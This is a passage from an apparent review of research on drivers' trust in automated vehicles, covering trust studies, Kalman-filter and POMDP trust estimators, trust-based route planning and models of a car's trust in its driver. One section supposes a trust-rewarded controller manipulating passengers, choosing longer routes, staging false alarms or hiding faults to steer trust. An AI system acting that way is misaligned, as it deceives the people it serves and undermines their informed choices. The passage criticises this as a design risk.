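The conversion is only a convention, since someone whose ratings average 5.5 has not estimated that the car will cope three times in four. Researchers could avoid the problem by asking drivers how many out of 100 such vehicles they expect the car to stop for, and comparing their answers with test results.

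The estimate of trustworthiness can also be wrong. *CRiDiT* reports a trial in which 15 people used a chatbot. The software took its starting estimate, 0.925, from the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, so it classed the person as undertrusting at the start of every session, before the chatbot had answered anything. A carmaker would make the same mistake if it judged drivers' trust on a dark road against the car's overall record.

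How long a gap between a person's trust and the system's rated performance lasts matters as much as its size, since people need time to notice a change. In one session, an observer marked a chatbot down for a flawed answer that the person had not yet seen, and the gap jumped to +0.384, against a tolerance of 0.06. The person's trust fell from 0.876 to 0.650 at the next step. On the road, a similar gap can open when rain blocks a camera's view and the driver has not yet noticed.

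### How trust changes in the first hours

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether trust rises and falls with a car's accuracy. In the study, 42 students watched computer-generated videos of a Level 3 car meeting hazards such as a broken-down truck. The first ten videos were meant to induce overtrust in half the students, by showing the car always coping, and undertrust in the other half, by showing it always failing. Everyone then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times (95%, 80% or 70% accuracy). Each student went through all three accuracy levels in separate sessions, and filled in Holthausen's scale after the first ten videos and after each later one.

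Ratings moved quickly, as the averages for the first step show:

| First ten videos | Accuracy afterwards | Rating after the first ten | Rating after the next video |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 95% | 1.84 | 3.95 |
| All failures | 80% | 1.64 | 3.38 |
| All failures | 70% | 1.56 | 3.30 |
| All successes | 80% | 5.29 | 4.45 |
| All successes | 70% | 5.45 | 4.33 |

Students who had seen only successes and then saw the 95% accurate car did not change their ratings significantly. Across all 20 videos, students gave higher ratings to more accurate cars, and what they saw in the first ten videos made no significant difference. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that people quickly calibrated their trust to the car's actual performance.

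The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the students gave them after seeing what the car did. Someone who learned nothing and rated every success 5 and every failure 2 would average 4.85 for the 95% car, 4.4 for the 80% car and 4.1 for the 70% car, which looks like calibration. The students' ratings partly followed this pattern, dropping sharply after a single failure and rising again after the next success.

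The label "overtrust" is also doubtful. After ten successes the students' average rating was 5.33, which converts to 0.72. That is well below the 95% car's accuracy and almost equal to the 70% car's, so these students never overtrusted as measured by the signed gap. The conversion is rough, but the experiment defined overtrust by what the students had watched, without comparing their trust and the car's accuracy on a common scale.

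Before the outcome of each video, the students also said whether they would take over. These choices are a closer measure of what the students expected, and they gave a different result. The share of choices that matched the outcome did not vary significantly with accuracy, but it was higher among students who had started with successes. Those who had started with failures changed their minds more often after seeing what the car did. However, the choices reflect both trust and skill at spotting trouble. Failures came with fog or snow, and only three of the successful videos had bad weather, so an observant student could have guessed the outcome from the weather.

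*From Overtrust to Distrust* tested 26 students in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while they tapped targets on a tablet, and it prompted them to take over for a disabled car, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian, always in that order. They rated their trust after a practice drive and after each takeover request, using nine statements about how well they understood the system and how well it performed. The half with lower trust after practice gained 1.37 points on a seven-point scale by the third request, while the other half gained 0.69. Neither group's trust changed significantly at the fourth request.

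The paper interprets this as calibration, but it did not measure how well the car performed, so the rise in trust could equally be growing overtrust. Regression to the mean may also explain part of the difference between the halves, since people who score low partly by chance tend to score higher the next time.

Students who reported more trust also tapped more targets, with a correlation of 0.431. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, which a correlation of that size cannot reach with 26 people. The analysis probably treated each student's four measurements as coming from different people, which makes the link look more certain than it is. Reaction times to the requests did not change significantly, but the data are compatible with drivers being almost half a second slower at the fourth request than at the first. A car at 110 km/h travels about 14 metres in that time.

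### Do losses of trust outweigh gains?

People often say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) tested this in two simulator studies of a Level 3 car. In the first, 31 people played Tetris while the car overtook other traffic on a motorway. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through, gave a warning, slowed down and stopped safely at the roadside.

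Three overtaking manoeuvres and one take-over request raised this group's average trust from 5.04 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale. The malfunction then lowered it to 5.06, erasing nearly all of that gain, but it recovered to 5.74 after the next manoeuvre. By the end of that phase, the group trusted the car about as much as the people who had seen no malfunction.

Part of the 0.63 fall in measured trust may come from the questionnaire, which had seven statements straight after the malfunction but five at the measurements just before and after that one. Trust fell by only 0.11 at the same point in the group with no malfunction, which suggests that most of the 0.63 fall was real.

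Routine requests to take over had less predictable effects. The first caused a small, temporary dip in trust. After the second, trust in the group with no malfunction fell from 5.72 to 5.12, and it was 5.02 when the study ended. This drop was about as large as the one caused by the malfunction, although the car was working as designed. In *From Overtrust to Distrust*, by contrast, trust rose over the first three requests. People can see a request as a failure or as evidence that the car can detect its limits, and their interpretation may depend on what they expected.

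The second study supports this explanation. Some of its 47 participants were told beforehand that reflections could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they practised with such a malfunction. When it happened again during the drive, their trust did not fall significantly (5.75 to 5.67), while it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among people who had received neither the warning nor the practice. The warning did not significantly lower trust at the start either. Each of these groups had only 11 or 12 people, too few to rule out a modest drop.

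A single failure therefore seems to lower trust more than a single success raises it, but the loss can be brief. In the video experiment, the students' trust settled within about two videos after a run of successes and about four after a run of failures, so recovery was slower. Yet their first step upwards was larger than their first step downwards, which may be because people who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move down.

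Trust should recover after a harmless fault that the car handled well. But if the failure exposed a lasting weakness, such as missing stationary vehicles at night, the driver's trust should stay below its old level to account for that weakness.

### What changes over weeks on the road

*Trust in automated vehicles* describes a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people drove the same route ten times in two months with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth, and never fell substantially. The participants had read about the system's limits in the manual, but the limits they did not encounter on the road dropped out of their understanding of how it worked.

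Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, observed behaviour on the road. They lent Volvos to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks and filmed them on motorways and similar roads. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by version. The table gives the share of driving time in which people were handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or doing similar tasks:

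| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | Manual driving, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B were at first more attentive with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were less attentive with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its training had emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard mainly about the system's limits. Group C also had the newest software and used automation more, so the study can't isolate the effect of training.

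The increases are based on very little driving with Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, group A used it for one hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours, so group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. Group B's increase was statistically significant and group A's was not. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, similarly reports that signs of disengagement more than doubled in a month, but it is not independent support because it draws on the same ten drivers as group A.

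Drivers also learn how the monitoring works. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), they drove over 12,000 miles and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* adds that many learned when to expect the warnings, and some used this to continue with distracting activities. A hand on the wheel may therefore show only that the driver knows when the next warning is due.

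Some road evidence does not show drivers becoming less attentive. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed 30 new users of five Level 2 models for six to eight weeks. One day a week, the drivers had to drive their usual commute without automation. This made the comparison fairer, because drivers who choose freely tend to use automation on easy roads, where they might be more distracted anyway. Warnings became more frequent with use, but drivers showed no significant increase in fatigue or fidgeting and tended to drive manually in demanding conditions. The team argues that the drivers' secondary tasks are also evidence against the assumption that automation leads to dangerous distraction.

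Differences between systems may explain some of the disagreement. Tesla owners interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* described becoming complacent with Autopilot, including one stretch of 44 miles without looking up. The interviews contained no evidence of complacency with the test version of Full Self-Driving. Perhaps it made mistakes often enough to keep people watching, which would fit the complacency that the NTSB described in Tempe.

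### Is trust the right thing to measure?

In several of these studies, people's stated trust only weakly predicted their reliance. The correlation of 0.431 between trust and tapping on a tablet means that trust accounted for about 19% of the variation. In the video experiment, trust ratings reflected the car's accuracy, while choices about taking over reflected the first ten videos. People may also describe their own behaviour too favourably. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* surveyed Level 2 drivers, who said they monitored the car most of the time and seldom did other things. This is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of group C in Boston.

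Defenders of trust questionnaires can fairly reply that Lee and See's account predicts only a loose link between trust and reliance, because trust is just one influence on reliance. A perfect correlation would make the questionnaire redundant. But a loose link also means that a trust score alone can't show whether a driver is watching the road.

A second objection is that many studies do not measure trust at all. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* criticizes researchers for treating reliance as evidence of calibrated trust, which leaves them unable to find a difference between the two. The paper also argues that calibration makes sense only in "small worlds", where people know the options, the possible outcomes and what counts as a correct answer. It gives the example of a hiker who follows correct advice about the shortest path but slips in a storm and is injured, a case where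 whether the advice deserved trust was not the most important question.

The paper argues that better mathematics, with known payoffs and an ideal decision-maker as the benchmark, is enough only once someone has defined the problem. It accepts that trust is relevant and that calibration is useful for well-defined tasks.

A driver supervising a Level 2 car has a clear aim, and engineers can test whether the car stops for a parked truck. But nobody can list everything that might appear on a road, and there is no reliable estimate of the car's trustworthiness in untested situations to compare with the driver's trust.

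Reliance is a better measure than trust of whether a Level 2 driver is safe at a given moment, because a crash depends on where she is looking and not on her opinion of the car. Trust matters when choosing a remedy. Better information about the car's limits might have helped the driver in San Antonio if he overtrusted it, but a stricter monitor would have been more useful if he was only looking for a charging station. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure what he expected and what he did separately.

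### What simulators cannot show about rare failures

Most experiments on trust in automated vehicles take place in simulators and last about two hours per person, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. Suppose a car meets a hazard it can't handle once every 1,000 hours. A study with 26 people would then cover 52 hours and have about a 5% chance of including at least one such event.

Researchers therefore schedule the failures, which makes them common. In the video experiment, even the most accurate car failed once in less than nine minutes. Such frequent failures give people good reason to stay alert, so these studies may underestimate the complacency that develops over months without incident. But participants know that a simulated crash can't hurt them, which may make them more willing to look away than they would be on a motorway. These two biases work in opposite directions and nobody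 knows their size, so researchers can't simply correct for them.

Simulators can show how people react to a failure soon after they first encounter a system, but not how an owner reacts after 1,000 uneventful hours or how long a real fright affects trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* suggests that rare, unexpected events may affect trust more strongly and for longer than familiar ones, and calls for much longer studies.

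Road trials involve real danger, but so far they have been too short to answer this. The four weeks in Boston produced only 31.5 hours of analysed driving with Pilot Assist across all 29 people. If a system failed once every 1,000 hours, a study would need about 30 times as much driving to expect one failure.

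## Can a vehicle estimate its driver's trust and correct it?

Software can roughly estimate a driver's trust during a drive, but there is much less evidence that a car can then correct it. Live estimates are appealing because trust can become too high or too low within minutes. If the software detected that a driver expected too much of the car on a dark road, it could prompt her earlier to take over, and if she expected too little, it could explain a manoeuvre before she cancelled it.

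Engineers call trust a hidden state, meaning that it influences behaviour but no sensor records it directly. Questionnaires give some measure of it, but *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles under Distinct Driving Styles* notes that they have limited resolution over time. Some researchers try to estimate trust from bodily signals instead, as in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022). Others infer it from what a car can easily record, such as where the driver looks, when she takes over and how long she leaves the automation on. This requires a model of how experience changes trust and another of how trust affects behaviour.

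### A Kalman filter, step by step

A team at the University of Michigan built such an estimator for a Level 3 car that warns its driver of obstacles. It uses a state-space model, which has one equation for the hidden quantity and one for the measurements. In simplified form:

next trust = a × current trust + effect of the latest event + random change

observed behaviour = c × trust + random variation

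The event is a correct warning, a false alarm or a missed obstacle, and each has its own effect on trust. The number a sets how much of the earlier trust carries over. The team measured the share of time the driver looked at a tablet, the share of time she used the automation, and how fast she scored points in a game on the tablet.

A Kalman filter combines the two equations. It predicts the new level of trust from the event, compares the behaviour expected at that level with the observed behaviour, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the observation. The estimate moves further when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the measurement.

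This example of a single update uses invented numbers and only one measurement, gaze. Trust runs from 0 to 100, carries over fully from one update to the next (a = 1), and drops by 5 after a false alarm. A driver with a trust of 55 is expected to look at the tablet 55% of the time (c = 1). Uncertainty is given as a variance, the square of the typical error. The current estimate is 60 with a variance of 48, and the car has just given a false alarm.

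| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict trust after the false alarm | 60 − 5 | 55 |
| Add the uncertainty of the change | 48 + 16 | Variance 64 |
| Compare observed with expected gaze | 75 − 55 | 20 points more than expected |
| Weigh prediction against measurement | 64 ÷ (64 + 256) | 0.2 |
| Correct the estimate | 55 + 0.2 × 20 | 59 |
| Reduce the uncertainty | (1 − 0.2) × 64 | Variance 51.2 |

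The 256 is the variance of the error in measuring trust from gaze, which corresponds to a typical error of 16 points. Because gaze is so unreliable, the estimate moves only a fifth of the way towards the level of trust that gaze suggests. Even so, the driver's long looks at the tablet cancel most of the fall in trust that the model predicted from the false alarm. This adjustment is correct if she was looking at the tablet because she still trusted the car, but not if she was reading an urgent message.

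The Michigan team collected data from 80 people, who each drove twice in a simulator, with 12 events per drive. Depending on the group, the warning system was either always right or wrong in four of the 12 events. People reported after each event whether their trust had risen or fallen, and a questionnaire after each drive measured their overall trust. The team fitted the model to data from 76 people and tested it on the other four. The model's typical error was below 10 points out of 100 for one of them and below 20 for the other three.

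The test included only four people, and an error approaching 20 points is large when a single event could change reported trust by at most six, since the team counted each step of reported change as three points. The filter may estimate roughly how trusting a driver is, but it can't reliably detect the effect of one false alarm. After one false alarm, a driver reported less trust but looked at the tablet more, used the automation more and scored more points, and the filter's estimate of trust rose.

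The filter also needs the type of each event as input. A car can recognize a false alarm when it gets closer and detects nothing there, but it can't recognize a miss when it happens, because it hasn't detected the obstacle. In the simulator, the software had this information, but on the road it would have to infer a miss from later sensor readings or ask the driver. In the San Antonio crash, a filter that relied on the Ford's own detections would probably have had no event to process until the impact.

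### From an estimate to an action

An estimate of trust doesn't tell the car what to do. For that, several teams use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when an important fact is hidden. It consists of:

- a state that is at least partly hidden, such as whether the driver's trust is high or low;
- observations that depend on the state, such as whether she follows advice;
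- actions, such as showing more or less information;
- probabilities for how the state changes after each action and for what the software will observe in each state;
- a reward, which scores the outcomes.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The software keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every observation. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that the driver's trust is high. Suppose also that drivers with high trust accept advice 90% of the time, and drivers with low trust 40%. If the driver rejects a piece of advice, the chance that her trust is high falls to (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6), or 20%. The software then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, including rewards later in the trip.

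In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) tried this in a computer game. Players searched buildings for gunmen while a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Light armour therefore saved time on average only when the chance of gunmen was below 20%. Players could lose time both by rejecting good advice and by following bad advice.

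The software inferred trust from whether players followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to respond. It then chose how much information the robot should display, because more detail can raise trust but also takes effort to read. Akash and colleagues compared three adaptive policies with a robot that did not adapt. They report that adjusting the display to the estimated trust and workload can optimize the joint performance of human and robot.

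*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) applies the same approach to cars, modeling trust and workload in hands-off Level 2 driving. The patent *System and method for providing adaptive trust calibration in driving automation* describes a car that determines the driver's gaze from camera images and uses it, along with her reliance on the automation, to set how much information she gets.

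### Choosing a route by trust

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, used a POMDP to choose an automated car's route. They first showed 100 people online videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Each person saw nine approaches, said whether they would take over, and rated their trust after watching the outcome. Trust tended to rise when people let the car drive, and to stay level or fall when they took over.

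The team then gave the planner a reward for each encounter, plus 5 for a stretch of empty road:

| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Oncoming truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car handles it safely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Human drives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the planner accounted for trust, its route had the truck first, then an empty stretch, the obstacle and finally the pedestrian. When it didn't, the route began with the pedestrian and ended with the truck. Twenty-two people then drove in a simulator, 11 on each route. Those on the trust-based route took over less often, earned significantly more reward and generally gave more favourable answers afterwards.

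Both routes had the same encounters in a different order, so a person who never took over would have earned 11 on either. Because the simulated car never failed, the score could fall only when someone took over. The experiment therefore shows that people intervene less when the easy encounters come first, but not whether they would have intervened when they needed to. The team also fixed both routes in advance, so the car did not adapt to the trust its drivers reported along the way.

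### Models fitted to one driver

The Michigan filter used average parameters for everyone. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) fitted a separate model to each of 16 people. In a simulator, participants travelled through a town with construction zones and could switch the automation on or off as they liked. At traffic lights and stop signs, they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. The paper calls the car Level 3, but participants were instructed to pay attention and be ready to take control at any time, which is closer to the driver's duty at Level 2.

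The model updates each of the three ratings every second:

next value = a × current value + b × (1 in a construction zone, otherwise 0) + c

It then predicts that the driver will use the automation if her trust or workload is above its threshold, or if the risk she perceives is below its threshold. Each driver has her own thresholds. The model is "hybrid" because the ratings vary continuously while the automation is either on or off. Only 12 numbers have to be fitted for each person, so a few minutes of driving provide enough data.

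When the model was fitted to whole drives, its typical error was within 10 points out of 100 on all three ratings for 9 of the 16 people. It correctly predicted whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 people, but for three of them it always predicted that nothing would change.

Predicting new behaviour was harder. For seven people whom the model described well, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted it to the first half of each person's drive and tested it on the second. All three errors stayed within 10 points for only one person. The on-or-off predictions were more than 80% accurate for four people, and 67%, 41% and 36% accurate for the other three. Prediction was difficult partly because some people's ratings barely changed in the first half, which gave the model little to learn from.

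The personal thresholds do make a rating easier to interpret. People use the scale differently, so a trust rating of 60 out of 100 is more informative if we know that this driver switches the automation on at 70. The fitted thresholds also suggest that trust does not determine everyone's choices. For three of the 16 people, only perceived risk crossed its threshold, so a car that tracked only their trust would not have detected what made them switch.

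### Keeping every possibility that fits

A Kalman filter requires an estimate of how large the random errors are, which is hard to get with so little data per person. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) assumes only that the errors stay within certain limits. Its software keeps the set of all trust, risk and workload values that fit the record so far. Each second, it expands the set to allow for possible changes, then removes values that do not fit the driver's recent use of the automation. When the driver gives a rating, it also removes values that do not fit the rating. If no values are left, the model must be wrong, and the software refits it at the next rating.

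The team ran the experiment with 20 people and excluded five, three because they never switched the automation on or off while the model was learning and two because they crashed. The results list 14 people. For 11 of them, the set agreed with at least 75% of the ratings in the test period, and for four it agreed with all of them. But for two of those four, the set covered more than a third of all possible values, and a set that large is hard to contradict. The best result was much more informative because the set agreed with every rating while covering an average of 0.4% of the possible values.

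Jeevanandam and Jain also tested how well the estimates predict whether a driver will be using the automation later. The table gives the chance that the software gives a higher score to a random moment with the automation on than to a random moment with it off, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The particle filter is a probabilistic method that tracks 1,000 possible states at once.

| Time ahead | Model without updates | Particle filter | Set-based estimator |
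|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 60 seconds | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

These are averages across people. For the median driver at 60 seconds, the set-based estimator scored 0.87 and the model without any updates scored 0.82, so updating the model added little for many drivers. Oddly, predictions also improved further into the future. The longer forecasts may have covered a different and easier part of the drive.

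### Has a car corrected anyone's trust?

Answering this requires closed-loop tests, in which the software acts on its trust estimate during the drive and the driver reacts. The Michigan team only estimated trust, as did Jeevanandam and Jain, who leave a closed-loop test of the set-based method to future work. The hybrid model has not had a closed-loop test either. In both of their experiments the automation never failed, so the data include no driver who found out that she had trusted it too much.

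Closed-loop trials exist. Jeevanandam and Jain cite seven papers for the claim that adapting to a person's estimated state has measurably improved performance or safety. The papers cover systems such as the armour game, a tutoring program and a robot that clears tables, and at least two concern automated driving. Another, by Wielatz, Pandya and colleagues (2025), examines the role of dispositional trust in adaptive calibration. Disposition matters because a message that reassures a sceptical driver might make a trusting one complacent. But success in a game or with a robot is weak evidence about cars, where mistakes are more serious and a driver may use the system for years.

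### The same behaviour with different causes

A controller has to distinguish trust from tiredness and distraction, because each calls for a different response. A driver who overtrusts the car needs to learn its limits, one who is falling asleep needs to stop, and one with a crying child in the back needs fewer messages.

Combining several signals should help, since a sleepy driver who ignores the road will probably get little done on a tablet either. But each signal has to add information that the others don't. The Michigan filter treats gaze and tablet scores as independent evidence of trust, although people who look at the tablet more will tend to score higher. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $35 for a high score, so wanting the bonus could have raised both measures and therefore the estimate of trust.

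Modelling workload and perceived risk alongside trust is a better response, but it requires more assumptions. For the armour game, Akash and colleagues assumed that trust affects only whether people follow advice and that workload affects only how quickly they respond. If a player followed the robot's advice because she was too busy to think, their model would have treated that as trust.

At Level 2 the car can respond to a driver's inattention without knowing its cause, so it should base its attention warnings on her gaze rather than on an estimate of her trust. The estimate could still help decide what to tell her afterwards. At Level 3 she is allowed to look away, so her gaze is even weaker evidence of whether she trusts the car too much.

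### When does correcting trust become manipulation?

A controller rewarded for trust will raise trust whether or not that trust is warranted. The route planner shows how this could happen. Its reward is 3 if the car handles a pedestrian successfully, −9 if the car fails, and 0 if the human takes over. Letting the car act therefore has a higher expected reward than a takeover whenever the car succeeds more than 75% of the time. At 80%, the expected reward is 3 × 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the planner would still increase its reward by arranging the trip to discourage takeovers, even though the car would fail at one pedestrian in five.

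Sheng and colleagues also tried planning for the highest possible trust on arrival, because that trust may influence whether people adopt automated vehicles. The planner then chose a longer route instead of the shortest one. A carmaker could benefit from that choice while the passenger spent more time travelling.

In defence of the planner, the car in the experiment handled every encounter safely, so people who took over less were not overtrusting it. The planner starts with easy encounters, as driving instructors do. Sheng and colleagues also suggest showing users the trade-offs between trust, distance and energy so that they can choose, and a nervous passenger who knowingly picked a longer, calmer route would not have been manipulated.

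A more general remedy is to reward the controller for keeping the gap between trust and trustworthiness small, which would penalize it for pushing trust too high. This would remove the incentive to make everyone trust the car more, but the controller could still close the gap by frightening an overtrusting driver with a false alarm or hiding a fault from a nervous one. The driver's trust would then be at the right level but unwarranted, so designers would also have to restrict the controller to accurate information about what the car can do. Even then, someone has to supply the figure for trustworthiness, and a manufacturer has a commercial reason to set it high.

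### What a wrong estimate can do

Suppose the car is 70% reliable on a stretch of road, and the software estimates the driver's trust at 60 out of 100. Even if the two scales were comparable, an error of 20 points, the upper end of what the Michigan team found, would mean her true trust could be anywhere from 40 to 80. She needs reassurance at 40 but a warning at 80, so if the software reassures her when her trust is 80, it makes a dangerous situation worse.

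Needless reassurance is a more serious mistake than needless warnings, because it may lead the driver to stop watching the road, while the warnings may lead her to switch off a useful system. Designers can therefore let the trust estimate add protection but never remove it. Jeevanandam and Jain, for instance, propose giving highly trusting drivers more notice before a takeover, because such drivers tend to take over poorly. If the estimate is wrong, the driver only gets the request earlier than she needed it, as long as the car does not shorten the notice for drivers it rates as less trusting.

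The set-based method suits this kind of caution because the software can plan for the highest trust in the set instead of the most likely value. But if a driver's set covers a third of all possibilities, the car would treat her as overtrusting most of the time and behave much as if it had no estimate.

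## How can a vehicle work out how far to rely on its driver or a remote assistant?

Before handing over control, the vehicle's software needs to estimate how likely the driver is to succeed at the task it is about to give her. This estimate is called artificial trust, where the vehicle is the trustor and the person is the trustee. The driver's own trust in the car is a poor guide to whether she can take over from it.

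Few trust researchers have studied how a car can work out how far to rely on a person. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews mathematical models of a robot's trust in others and of others' trust in the robot. From 1,916 search results covering 2013 to 2023, the review kept 101 papers that proposed a model and tested it, often only in simulation. Nine of these dealt with autonomous vehicles. Going by the review's descriptions, five of the nine are about drivers' trust in the vehicle, two are about traffic flow and two are about navigation, so none of them has a car rate its driver. But the search required the word "trust", so it would have missed work on the same problem under names such as "driver readiness".

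### Abilities and requirements

A team at the University of Michigan published a model in 2021 that describes tasks and people on the same scales. A task requires a level, from 0 to 1, of each ability that matters, such as noticing hazards or controlling the car. The person also has a level of each ability, which the car's software has to estimate. It keeps a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*, and treats every level between them as equally likely. Before any observations, *l* is 0 and *u* is 1.

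Trust is the probability that the person will succeed. For one ability with a required level *r*, it is:

- 1 if *r* is at or below *l*;
- (*u* − *r*) ÷ (*u* − *l*) if *r* lies between the bounds;
- 0 if *r* is at or above *u*.

The middle formula gives the share of the possible range that lies above the requirement. The software multiplies the results for all the abilities because the person needs every one.

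This is a special case of a formula that the team also uses for human trust. In general, a person with ability *a* meets a requirement *r* with probability (1 ÷ (1 + e^(β(*r* − *a*))))^ζ, and the trustor averages this probability over all the levels of ability it considers possible. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, so someone slightly below the requirement still has a fair chance of succeeding. β sets how steep the curve is, and ζ adjusts its shape. For a machine trustor, the team makes β very large, which turns the curve into a step, so the person succeeds if her ability reaches the requirement and fails otherwise.

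After each task, the software adjusts the bounds for every ability:

| Outcome | *r* is below *l* | *r* is between *l* and *u* | *r* is above *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No change | *l* rises to *r* | *u* rises to *r* |
| Failure | *l* falls to *r* | *u* falls to *r* | No change |

An expected result, such as failure at a very hard task, leaves the range unchanged. A result inside the range narrows it, and a surprising result widens it.

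### One success and one failure

In this example, a car twice asks a new driver to take over. Each pair gives the required levels of noticing hazards and controlling the car, in that order. The last column shows how far the car should rely on her for a takeover that requires (0.6, 0.7).

| Observed so far | Noticing hazards | Controlling the car | Trust for (0.6, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
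| Success at (0.4, 0.5) | 0.4 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Then failure at (0.8, 0.9) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

In the last row, the first factor is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (0.8 − 0.4) and the second is (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5), so both are 0.5. If darkness raises the first requirement to 0.7 and the driver stays the same, the first factor drops to 0.25 and trust drops to 0.125.

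The car can also make the task easier by slowing down and asking for help earlier. If this reduced the requirements to (0.5, 0.6), both factors would be 0.75 and trust would rise to 0.56.

### What the Michigan team tested

The team's experiment measured human trust in a vehicle. The 284 participants, recruited online, rated how much "sensing" and "processing" an automated car would need for each of four driving tasks. They then watched videos of a simulated car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and after each video rated their trust in the car to carry out the fourth.

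The model predicted these ratings with a mean absolute error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than one step on the seven-point scale that people used. Two other models had errors of 0.220 and 0.280. The difference between the best two models' errors is about as large as the variation between rounds of testing.

The model with an error of 0.280 does not account for differences between tasks. The model with an error of 0.220 comes from *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), which found that people's trust in a robot can differ substantially from task to task. In the Michigan comparison, this model estimated how similar two tasks are from the wording of their descriptions. This method can show that parking by day resembles parking at night, but it does not directly measure which is harder.

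The team tested machine trust only in simulations, with no human participants. It invented a trustee with two unnamed abilities and generated random tasks. The software's estimate of those abilities became more accurate as it observed more outcomes. A model that predicts what people think of a car may still be bad at predicting whether a driver will brake in time.

### Where the model goes wrong

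When the driver fails at (0.8, 0.9), the update rule lowers the upper bound for both abilities, even though the driver may have fallen short in only one. The resulting trust for the (0.6, 0.7) takeover is too low, at 0.25. A calculation that excludes only the combinations of abilities that would have succeeded gives 0.36.

The rule can also be far too optimistic. Suppose the same driver fails at an easy takeover that requires (0.2, 0.3). The lower bounds fall to those levels, and since the formula gives full trust at or below the lower bound, the software predicts with certainty that she would succeed at the takeover she has just failed. The rule also can't represent a driver who succeeds nine times in ten, and a hundred successes at one level have the same effect as a single success.

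For long-term use, the team proposes another method that records the share of successes at each combination of requirements and finds the bounds that best fit those shares. This handles occasional lapses but needs much more data. The simulation divided the two abilities into 100 combinations, and a driver might face only a few takeover requests a month.

Multiplying the factors assumes that the abilities are independent. But alcohol and tiredness impair both noticing and steering, so a driver who is weak at one is more likely to be weak at the other. In the example, each ability has a 0.5 chance of being sufficient, so the model gives a 0.25 chance of success. If the two were always sufficient or insufficient together, the chance would be 0.5.

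Someone also has to set the requirements, which the Michigan team acknowledges is a drawback because ratings of difficulty are subjective. As the effect of darkness in the example shows, an engineer who sets one requirement 0.1 too low would double the car's trust in the driver.

### Can she do it, and will she?

Ability is only part of trustworthiness. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a teammate can do a task from whether she will do it. Her willingness may depend on the task, for instance on how much effort it takes or whether she would rather do something else. The operator in Tempe had been trained to brake but was watching a television show. The capability model can add dimensions for qualities such as integrity, but a long record of past tasks would not show that a driver has looked down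 in the last two seconds.

The same paper points out that nobody has a true value of a person's trustworthiness to compare the software's estimate with. This is only partly a problem for takeovers, because the car can record whether each one succeeded, and engineers can check the estimates against those results across many drivers. They can't observe what would have happened when the car classified the driver as unfit and stopped instead.

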